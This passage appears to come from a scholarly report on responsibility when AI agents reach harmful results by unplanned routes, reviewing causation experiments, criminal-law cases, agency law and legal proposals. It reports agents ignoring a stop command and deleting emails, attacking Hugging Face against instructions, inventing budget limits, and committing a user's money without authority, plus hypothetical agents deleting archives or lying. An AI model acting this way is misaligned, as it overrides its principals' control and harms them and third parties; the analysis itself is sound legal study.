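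The second study divided about 160 people among three versions. When Henry told the AI to make money by hacking the bank, participants rated him as more causal than the AI, at 82 to 62 (effect size 0.52). When he asked only for money, they rated the AI higher, at 80 to 51 (effect size 0.69). In the third version, Henry mentioned his political ambitions without asking for anything, and the AI decided to acquire money and power. The ratings were close to those in the second version, at 78 for the AI and 48 for Henry.

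Carro and Lagnado suggest that autonomy explains the reversal, because people hold the human responsible when the AI seems merely to follow orders. However, Henry's intention and guilt change between the first two versions along with the AI's freedom to choose the means. One version describes a "malicious user" who requests a crime, while the other describes a user with a harmless request. Isolating the effect of the AI's freedom would require two versions with the same harmless result, one in which the user dictates the means and one in which the user leaves them open. In the third version, Henry scored nearly 50 on both causality and blame although he had only talked about his plans, so comparisons between ratings are more informative than the ratings themselves.

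### Exchanging the human and the AI

In the third study, 160 participants read stories in which the AI gave the instruction and Henry did the hacking. When the AI told him to hack the bank, his average causality rating was 83 and the AI's was 57, with an effect size of 0.67. When the AI asked only for money and he chose the crime himself, his average was 92 and the AI's was 25. Carro and Lagnado report an effect size of −0.28 for that comparison, which must be an error, since their test statistic implies a value of about 1.8.

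Participants blamed a human more than an AI in the same position. A human who hacked the bank on instruction received an average blame rating of 87, while an AI that did so received 47, an effect size of 1.51. When the hacker had also made the decision, the averages were 94 for the human and 74 for the AI, an effect size of 0.94. Participants apparently treated an order as much more of an excuse for an AI, possibly because they expected a person to be able to refuse.

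This fits the earlier distinction between a worker that closes the servers the treasurer listed and one that chooses which servers to close. But participants' ratings show only what they assumed about whether an AI under orders has a choice, and an AI agent may well be able to refuse a criminal instruction.

### Adding a developer and dividing the AI

The fourth study added the company that built the AI, and the fifth divided the AI into a language model, which turned Henry's request into steps, and an "agentic tool", which carried them out. Each had about 160 participants. Here are the average causality ratings, with those from the second study for comparison:

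| Parties in the story | Henry asked for the hacking | Henry asked only for money |
|---|---|---|
| Henry and the AI | Henry 82, AI 62 | Henry 51, AI 80 |
| Henry, the AI and its developer | Henry 86, AI 54, developer 78 | Henry 38, AI 73, developer 82 |
| Henry, the language model and the tool | Henry 89, model 52, tool 57 | Henry 25, model 69, tool 78 |

The developer had either released the AI after finding that it could help to attack banks, or failed to test it properly. Participants rated the developer much higher than the AI when Henry had asked for the hacking (effect size 0.84), and much higher than Henry when he had not (effect size 1.53). When Henry had not asked, the difference between the developer and the AI was small and not statistically significant for causality, but it was significant for blame.

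Carro and Lagnado also report that adding the developer lowered the ratings of the user but not of the AI, but the evidence for this is weak. Henry's causality rating fell by 13 points and the AI's by 6, and they found no significant difference between those changes. The stories also differ in that Henry explains in the second study, but not in the fourth, that he wanted to fund a political campaign. The first study's story left out the campaign too, and his rating there was 42, only four points higher than the 38 he received with a developer present.

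Dividing the AI had a clearer effect. When Henry had asked only for money, his causality rating was 25, about half his rating in the second study and well below the 42 in the first. His ratings for blame and foreseeability were lower too. When he had asked for the hacking, the division made little difference. So people may assign a user less of the responsibility when the AI is described as divided, at least if the AI chose the means. Carro and Lagnado compared groups recruited for different studies, so a firmer conclusion would require one experiment that randomly assigns people to read about a divided or an undivided AI.

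When the AI had chosen the means, participants rated the tool as slightly more of a cause than the language model (effect size 0.34). Carro and Lagnado connect this to earlier research in which people rated the person who carried out a plan as more of a cause than the person who instigated it. They also say that dividing the AI into these two components lowered its own causality rating from 80 to 69. But 69 is the rating for the language model alone, and the average for the two components is about 74, so the reported fall is probably too large.

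### Testing layers when the result is wanted

In all five studies the result was a crime with victims, and Carro and Lagnado never asked whether Henry did anything intentionally. When he asks only for money, the losses at the bank are an unwanted result, like the loss of the donor archive. When he asks for the hacking, it goes according to plan, so neither story has a deviant chain in the strict sense. With only two components, the studies also can't show whether judgments keep changing as a chain grows.

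The treasurer's case could be used for the missing experiment. Each participant would read either version (a), with the idle servers, or version (b), with the accidental credit, and the chain could have one, three or ten agents. Participants would then say whether she got the bill lowered, whether she did so on purpose, and how much credit she deserves. The stories would have to give the same overall chance of success for each number of agents. Otherwise, participants might give lower ratings for longer chains only because they believe those chains fail more often.

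The accounts predict that people who use the naïve concept will say the treasurer got the bill lowered on purpose by both routes, while people who use the composite concept will say so only for the idle servers. They also predict that the number of agents will not affect either group's answers. But the results of dividing the AI suggest that people might see the treasurer as less of a cause as the chain grows. If that happened even with the idle servers, people would be responding to length itself, which Shepherd sees no reason to count against a person's control.

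The stories should also specify what each additional agent does. The boy who throws the vase makes his own decision, whereas an agent that forwards the treasurer's message unchanged does not. If an experiment mixed the two, researchers could not tell whether people's judgments depended on the number of agents or the number of decisions.

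## How the law treats results reached by an unplanned route

Even if nobody has a good definition of deviance, a court has to convict or acquit, or decide whether one party owes another money, whereas philosophers can leave a hard case open for decades and participants in an experiment can answer "3" on a scale from 0 to 6.

Courts can often hold someone responsible without deciding whether anyone acted intentionally. A driver who carelessly hits a cyclist owes compensation even if she meant no harm, and a company may have to pay for damage its employees cause at work. Even when intent matters, judges may assess it by a person's words and conduct. Gervais and Nay give the example of *Lucy v. Zehmer*, in which a man signed an agreement to sell his farm and later said he had been joking. The court enforced the sale because a reasonable person would have taken him seriously.

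Deviance matters most in criminal law, where murder requires a death as well as a guilty state of mind. The gunman whose shot stampeded the pigs had that state of mind, and his victim died. He is guilty of murder if the law treats him as having caused the death, and otherwise only of attempted murder. English judges must impose a life sentence for murder but can choose a shorter one for attempted murder.

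### Attempts that succeed by accident

Bernstein argues in *Deviant Causation and the Law* that such cases blur the line between an attempt and a completed crime. Someone attempts a crime by intending it and taking a substantial step towards it, and the crime is complete when the intended result follows. Courts usually test causation by asking whether the result would have happened but for the defendant's act. The gunman's shot passes this test, so Bernstein concludes that the law has to treat his lucky miss as a completed crime, though she thinks it should be only an attempt.

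In her main example, Bad Shot, Assassin A shoots at Victim and misses. The noise wakes Assassin B, whom a rival agency has sent to kill the same man, and B shoots him dead. B would have stayed asleep if A had not fired.

Bernstein distinguishes two ways events can depart from a plan. A chain is process-divergent if the events leading to the result differ in kind from those the person planned, as when a stampede, rather than a bullet, kills the victim. It is outcome-divergent if the result itself differs in kind. For example, Jane puts slow poison in Jacintha's toothpaste, but Jacintha chokes to death on the toothpaste. Bad Shot diverges in neither way, since A planned a death by gunshot and got one, yet Bernstein thinks A is guilty only of an attempt. In another of her cases, Jane's bullet bounces off a slab of marble before killing Jacintha, and Bernstein thinks Jane is arguably responsible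 for the death. So how far events strayed from the plan does not by itself settle these cases.

Bernstein also doubts that anyone could measure how much the process and the outcome diverged from the plan. In her example, Maya plans to poison Tegan at 10 p.m. under storm clouds, but runs late mixing the poison and instead pushes her off a balcony at 10:45 under a clear sky. This example is weaker than the others because Maya evidently changed her plan and then carried out the new one.

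Bernstein finds the same problem at an earlier stage of a crime, in the distinction between attempting it and merely preparing for it. In one example, Jane is driving to buy a hatchet to murder Jacintha with when she carelessly runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be Jacintha. According to Bernstein, the law has to treat this as an attempt, because the intention, the act and the intended death are all present.

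Existing legal rules seem to resolve some of these cases, but not all. According to criminal-law textbooks, the guilty state of mind must generally prompt the act that causes the harm, and Jane was not driving in order to hit anyone. Bad Shot falls under another rule, that a second person's free choice can break the chain of causation. Neither rule helps with the stampede, because the gunman fired in order to kill and the animals made no free choice in the legal sense.

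### The Model Penal Code's test

Section 2.03 of the Model Penal Code addresses the "Divergence Between Result Designed or Contemplated and Actual Result" named in its full title, which H2O's *Model Penal Code (MPC) 2.03 Causal Relationship Between Conduct and Result* reproduces. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, published the Code in 1962 as a model for state legislatures.

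Under this test, the prosecution must first show that the result would not have happened without the defendant's conduct. If the crime requires the defendant to have caused the result purposely or knowingly, the jury then compares the result with what the defendant had in mind. A difference does not help the defendant if it is only that someone else suffered the harm, or that the harm was less serious than planned. Otherwise, the result must involve the same kind of harm, and it must not be too remote or accidental to have a just bearing on the defendant's liability or the gravity of the offence.

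The Cowlitz Tribal Code's *Article II. Liability Principles* follows the same pattern and covers harm that "occurred in a different way". The Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §702-215* explains that the comparison concerns the defendant's culpability, and that whether the conduct caused the result is a separate question of fact. Philosophers draw a similar distinction between causing a result and bringing it about intentionally.

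Under this test, a jury could easily convict Jane of murder for the ricochet and acquit the gunman of murder for the stampede. *Causation Established and Defined*, a commentary on Guam's criminal code, gives the hypothetical case of a man who dies of fright, exposure or a lightning strike after someone intentionally shoots him. The attacker is guilty of some crime in any case, and the unplanned route affects only whether he is guilty of the more serious crime that requires a death.

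Bernstein attributes a suggestion in almost the same words to the legal philosopher Douglas Husak, although the words come from section 2.03. She objects that a blanket rule against deviant causation would excuse the ricochet, that philosophers have no principled way to identify deviance, and that any defendant could say, "I didn't mean it to happen like that". The first objection does not apply to section 2.03, which excuses only results that are too remote or accidental. The third applies to every rule that depends on a defendant's state of mind, which juries already infer from what people said and did.

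Her second objection is the serious one. The word "just" gives jurors no standard for how accidental is too accidental, so they must rely on their moral judgment, which may depend on how much they dislike the defendant, as Alicke and Rose would predict. Bernstein wants more detailed rules partly to reduce this bias. But such rules would probably run into the counterexamples that philosophers have been finding since the 1960s. Most states have not adopted section 2.03.

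New Jersey did adopt it, and its legislature added that a result may also be too "dependent on another's volitional act". Justia's *State v. Pelham* describes how the state's highest court applied this in 2003. Pelham, who had been drinking, drove into another car. The other driver was paralysed and needed a ventilator. Five months later, he chose to have doctors remove it. The court held that a patient's decision to stop life support does not break the causal chain between the crash and the death.

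### Unplanned routes in negligence cases

In negligence cases, courts ask what a careful person would have foreseen, because negligence doesn't require a plan that they could compare with the actual route. The cases Bernstein collects disagree about how precise that foresight must be.

In *Bunting v. Hogsett*, a train driver going far too fast saw a collision coming, reversed his engine, shut it off and jumped. The collision did not injure Bunting, but it restarted the empty engine, which then ran into his train and hurt him. Nobody could have predicted that route, yet the Pennsylvania Supreme Court let Bunting recover damages. In *Mauney v. Gulf Refining Co.*, by contrast, a woman fleeing a fire that Gulf Refining negligently started tripped over a chair in her own bakery and had a miscarriage. The Mississippi court denied her claim because the company could not have foreseen a chair that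 she herself had failed to see.

Asking only whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable may not reconcile the two. A second collision is the sort of harm that makes speeding trains dangerous, but people also get hurt running away from fires, so by that test the bakery owner should arguably have won. Bernstein cites the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, who complained that if courts always demanded such detailed foresight, people would seldom recover damages for this sort of knock-on harm.

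A lawsuit over the treasurer's lost donor archive would depend heavily on how specifically the court described the harm that had to be foreseeable. Few people could foresee that this worker would delete this archive to save on storage, but anyone who gives software permission to delete files can foresee that it might delete the wrong ones.

### When another person's choice breaks the chain

In *Causation in the Law* (1959), Hart and Honoré set out the principle that settles Bad Shot. If a second person makes a free, deliberate and informed choice to produce the harm, and is not acting in concert with the first, the law normally does not treat the first person as having caused it. Assassin B chose to kill for his own reasons, so A is guilty of attempted murder and B of murder.

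Another person's act can break the chain of causation if it is free and informed. In 2007 the House of Lords quashed the manslaughter conviction of a man called Kennedy, who had filled a syringe with heroin and handed it to another man, who injected himself and died. The man who died was an adult who knew what he was taking, so his choice broke the chain. In the earlier case of Pagett, a man held a girl as a shield while firing at police officers, who shot back and killed her. The Court of Appeal upheld his manslaughter conviction because the officers were defending themselves and so had not acted freely in the required sense.

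Courts convict the employer of a hired killer as an accomplice or instigator, even though the principle seems to let the employer off because the killer also chooses freely. An accomplice is liable for intentionally encouraging or helping with a crime that somebody else committed. This fits the distinction between killing someone and getting someone killed, and it explains how Anglo-American law can disagree with Blomberg about what caused the death and still punish the man who arranged it.

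If the second person does not understand what they are doing, the law treats them as an innocent agent and attributes the act to whoever is using them. For example, a man who tricks a postman into delivering a bomb is held responsible as if he had delivered it himself.

### The nurse, the child and the laudanum

*R v Michael* (1840) extends this idea to an innocent agent whom nobody had recruited. Catherine Michael wanted to kill her baby son, who was in the care of a nurse. She gave the nurse a bottle of laudanum, a form of opium, saying it was medicine and asking her to give him a teaspoonful each night. The nurse thought the boy didn't need it and left the bottle on the mantelpiece. A few days later, the nurse's small child took it down and gave the baby a fatal dose.

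If the nurse had followed Michael's instructions, she would have been a textbook innocent agent. Michael, the mother, argued that she had not caused the death because she had not told the child to give the poison. According to Legum's *R. v. Michael 173 ER 867*, the court held that she had caused it. The judges reasoned that a young child who knew nothing about the poison could not break the chain of causation, so in law it was as if Michael had given the poison herself.

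The verdict is easy to accept because the baby died from the poison his mother had sent to kill him, and the nurse, who thought it was medicine, had left the bottle where someone else could easily give him some. The result would probably be the same under Section 2.03.

It is less clear that Michael killed the baby intentionally in the philosophers' sense. Her plan relied on the nurse believing a lie, and the nurse didn't believe it. The child's act resembles the misdirected support form, which led the hosting company's sales agent to lower the treasurer's price although nobody on her side was using it for that purpose. If the treasurer did not get that discount on purpose, it is hard to say that Michael poisoned the baby on purpose through the child. One could reply that her plan was to put the poison where someone would give it to him, but that describes the plan in just enough detail to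 fit what happened. The court didn't have to choose between these descriptions, because it needed only an intention to kill, an act that caused the death, and nothing in between that excused her.

Gervais and Nay, following Gabriel Hallevy, accept that a less capable AI system could count as an innocent agent when someone uses it to commit a crime. This doctrine would cover a user who orders an AI to hack a bank. It would not make the treasurer guilty of anything in version (c), where the worker deletes the archive, because the doctrine attributes only the agent's act to the user. The user must still have a guilty mind, and the treasurer did not.

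### When the killer mistakes the victim

In 1858 a Prussian timber merchant named Rosahl promised to pay his workman, Rose, to kill a man named Schliebe. Rose waited by the road at dusk and killed Harnisch, a seventeen-year-old schoolboy, whom he shot after mistaking him for Schliebe. According to *Historical Criminal Cases*, a jury found Rosahl and Rose guilty, the court sentenced them to death, and both appealed to Prussia's highest court.

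Rose had no defence, because he killed the person he aimed at, and it did not matter that he was mistaken about who that person was. Rosahl's case was harder, because he had never meant any harm to Harnisch. For him, the killing was like a shot that hits the wrong person, which German lawyers usually treat as an attempt on the intended victim and, at most, a negligent killing of the other. The court nevertheless upheld Rosahl's conviction in 1859, holding that a mistake that did not excuse the killer could not excuse the man who had sent him.

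Germany's Federal Court of Justice faced a similar case in 1990. A farmer paid a man to kill the farmer's son, showed him a photograph and described the son's habits. The killer waited in a dark stable and shot a neighbour who looked like the son and came in carrying a bag, as the son usually did. The court held the farmer guilty of instigating murder. It reasoned that the mix-up was foreseeable from ordinary experience, so there was no reason to judge the farmer's act differently. The Prussian judges had simply said that the killer's mistake was irrelevant.

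The jurist Karl Binding had objected to the older ruling. Suppose Rose notices his mistake, goes back to his post and shoots Schliebe as well. Rosahl ordered one killing, but on the court's reasoning he seems answerable for two. A court could reply that he intended only one death, but it would then have to clear him of one of the killings. If it holds him responsible for the first, it has to clear him of killing Schliebe, the man he paid Rose to kill.

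The 1990 test at least depends on the right facts. The farmer left it to the killer to identify the victim, so a mistaken identification was a risk of the farmer's own plan. By the same reasoning, someone who orders an AI agent to break into a rival's server would be responsible if it broke into a similarly named company's server instead. But German law can treat Rosahl as an instigator only because Rose was a criminal in his own right. Software is not a criminal, so a court might compare the agent with the bullet after all.

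### When an accomplice departs from the plan

John Saunders wanted to be rid of his wife, and his friend Archer advised him to poison her and bought the poison. Saunders gave it to her in a roasted apple. She ate a little and passed the rest to their three-year-old daughter. Saunders said that apples were not good for small children, but he did not take the apple away, and the girl ate it and died.

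The judges in *Rex v Saunders and Archer* (1573) held Saunders guilty of murdering his daughter, who ate a poisoned apple he had meant for his wife. Hodder Education Magazines' *Transferred malice* explains that an intention to kill one person can serve as the guilty mind for killing another. The judges did not extend this principle to Archer, who had assented to the wife's death, because they regarded the daughter's death as a separate matter.

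Rosahl and Archer each helped to arrange one person's death, and someone else died. The courts' different rulings are consistent because the killers acted differently. Rose was still trying to carry out the plan when he shot Harnisch, while Saunders saw that the poison had gone to the wrong person and let it happen. The report of Archer's case draws a similar line with an example about arson. If I tell a man to burn a particular house, I am an accessory to burning the house next door if the fire spreads there, but not to burning a different house that he knowingly chooses instead.

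English courts have applied the same idea to violence that only one member of a group chose. In *Rex v Collison* (1831), two men went to steal apples and one of them attacked a person who tried to catch them. The judge told the jury to acquit the other if the two had agreed only to steal and the attack was impulsive. Courts later convicted accomplices who had merely foreseen that a companion might kill. The Supreme Court held in *Jogee* (2016) that this was wrong, as Oxford University Press's *Chapter 10 Interactive key cases* notes. Foresight is now evidence that an accomplice intended to help with the crime, but the prosecution must still prove that intention.

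The Saunders report also says that someone who orders a killing, but tells the killer to stop before he acts, is not an accessory to what the killer does afterwards. Private regret is not enough, because the killer has to hear that the order is withdrawn. The rule assumes that someone who hears a countermand can obey it, but the AI agent OpenClaw carried on deleting Summer Yue's emails after she told it to stop.

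### Subagents and later approval

Outside criminal law, the closest legal parallel to a chain of AI agents is a chain of human agents. American lawyers usually start from the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), the American Law Institute's summary of the subject. An agent acts on behalf of a principal, and may appoint a subagent to do part of the work if the agent has, or appears to have, the principal's permission. What the subagent does within that authority binds the principal as if the first agent had done it, and the first agent is responsible to the principal for the subagent's conduct.

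If the treasurer's assistant, planning agent and worker were people, the worker's dealings with the hosting company would bind the charity, and the charity could hold the assistant responsible for the lost archive. But an AI assistant cannot owe anybody money. The Restatement treats computer programs as tools of the people who use them, so only the charity and the companies that supplied the software could be liable.

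Agency law also allows a principal to approve an unauthorised act afterwards, which is called ratification. Suppose a charity's treasurer tells an AI worker not to sign anything, but it accepts a discounted two-year contract at $1,900 a month. She reads the contract the next morning, likes the price and keeps paying it. If a human agent had signed, she would have ratified the contract, and the charity would be bound from the day of the signature. She must know the important facts first, and she can't keep the discount while rejecting the two-year term. A court that refused to treat software as an agent could reach much the same result by finding that she accepted the company's offer by paying.

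Ratification makes the contract binding as if she had authorised it beforehand, even though she hadn't. Her approval came too late to be among the causes of the signature. Keil gives this reason for denying that "so be it" can turn an accident into part of a plan. Her intentional act was keeping the contract. The law has good reason to ignore the difference between authorising a contract and keeping it, because the hosting company needs to know whether it has a customer, and a person who knowingly takes the benefit of a deal should not be able to disown its costs. Neither reason requires a court to determine what she intended the night before.

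Similarly, if she learns about the accidental credit in version (b) and decides to keep it, she may become responsible for keeping it, for instance if the company paid it by mistake and asks for it back, but she still didn't lower the bill on purpose. Criminal law is stricter about timing. A person who applauds a murder afterwards is not a party to it, although helping the murderer escape is a separate crime.

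### What legislatures and courts have said about AI

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a lawsuit by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that someone else was at fault. So an unplanned route can still help a defendant in California, but only for reasons that would also apply without AI.

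In 2022 the European Commission proposed a directive that would have made it easier to prove that an AI system caused harm. It dropped the proposal in its 2025 work programme, not in early 2024, as Gervais and Nay state. The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product, and covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026.

*Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) discusses two American cases about decisions that people handed to software. In *Mobley v. Workday*, rejected job applicants sued Workday, whose tools screen candidates for employers. In 2024 a federal judge let part of the case proceed on the theory that Workday, not its software, had acted as the employers' agent. In *Louis v. SafeRent*, the judge held that landlords cannot "outsource" their duties under housing law to a firm that scores tenants. Both were early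 rulings on whether a claim could go ahead, and neither involved one AI agent passing work to another.

### Three proposals for chains of AI agents

Legal scholars have proposed several ways to fill that gap. These are proposals, and a court would be free to reject any of them.

Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, would use the log of what the user and the agents did to classify the harmful step rather than the whole incident. Judges would check whether the log contains a goal set by a human, whether a chain of subgoals connects that goal to the harmful step, whether the step was within the agent's permissions, and whether it crossed a high-risk boundary without confirmation. Irreversible and legally consequential steps would count as high-risk.

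In version (c), the log contains the treasurer's goal, and cutting storage costs connects that goal to the deletion. Yao would therefore call the deletion an unauthorised means to an authorised end. For such cases he borrows the rule that someone who hires an independent contractor without controlling how the contractor works is generally not liable for the contractor's methods. Responsibility would tend to fall on whoever built or deployed an agent that could delete an archive without asking.

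If the worker had instead closed servers to have fewer to monitor, it would have replaced her goal with its own. Yao compares this to an employee's "frolic", a departure from work so complete that the employer is no longer liable. The comparison is imperfect because an employee on a frolic can still be sued, while an AI agent can't. Yao would fill this gap by holding the developer strictly liable for a defective design. He would also require agents to keep tamper-evident logs. If records were missing, courts could draw conclusions against whoever controlled the logging.

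Mukherjee and Chang propose drawing the causal chain as a graph. Each person, company and AI agent is a node, and each instruction or design choice is an arrow with a heavy, moderate or light weight. A court would set the weights by examining what the AI system was optimised to do, what harm it could predict, and what safeguards it had. These would be evidence of the intent, foresight and care of the people behind it.

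In Mukherjee and Chang's example, a user asks an agent called CreatorBot for a report on market trends, and it launches several ScraperBots that copy protected material on a large scale. The innocent user's arrow gets a light weight, particularly if the product never disclosed that it used subagents. The arrow would be heavy for a user who told CreatorBot to bypass a competitor's access restrictions. The developer's arrow is heavy in either case, because Mukherjee and Chang suppose that internal tests had shown the system choosing infringement and that its logs had indicated this in advance.

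The conclusion depends mostly on those suppositions. A company with such records would be in trouble under existing law, and the graph would mainly help to present the evidence. The graph is less helpful when a system acquires a goal in training that nobody chose, because the system's goal is then poor evidence of what its developer intended. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for instance, were trying to do something OpenAI had told them not to do.

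Gervais and Nay would attribute an AI agent's conduct to the people behind it, without making the agent a legal person. They list five factors for deciding when to treat the conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose: how independently the system acts, how persistently it pursues a goal, whether it invites people to rely on it, how opaque it is, and how risky the setting is. The same conduct could count as intentional in a negligence case but not in a criminal one.

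They also report experiments in which AI agents negotiated with each other and invented budget limits and cost constraints that appeared nowhere in their instructions. Claude Code designed and ran these experiments and made the first assessment of the results, with little human steering, so they are more useful as an illustration than as a measurement. If the treasurer's worker won the discount in version (d) by inventing a board resolution that capped spending at $1,900, the treasurer would have got the discount intentionally without intentionally lying. The charity could still be liable for the lie, because agency law generally holds principals liable for misrepresentations that agents make within their authority.

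The proposals differ on how much responsibility or risk a user bears when leaving the means open. Yao holds that a user who sets only the goal is less responsible for how the agents reach it, while Gervais and Nay argue that a principal who delegates more discretion takes on more of the risk. These views conflict in Yao's own leading case, in which Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs for a sponsorship. He said he couldn't pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

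Yao asks how Heyneman and the agent's developer should share the loss, and concludes that a general request for access should not authorise a five-figure commitment. Gervais and Nay focus mostly on the other party to the deal, who may reasonably have believed that the agent could act for Heyneman. A court could accept both arguments by holding Heyneman to the deal if he had made the agent look authorised, then letting him recover the money from the developer. It could still find that he never intentionally bought a sponsorship.
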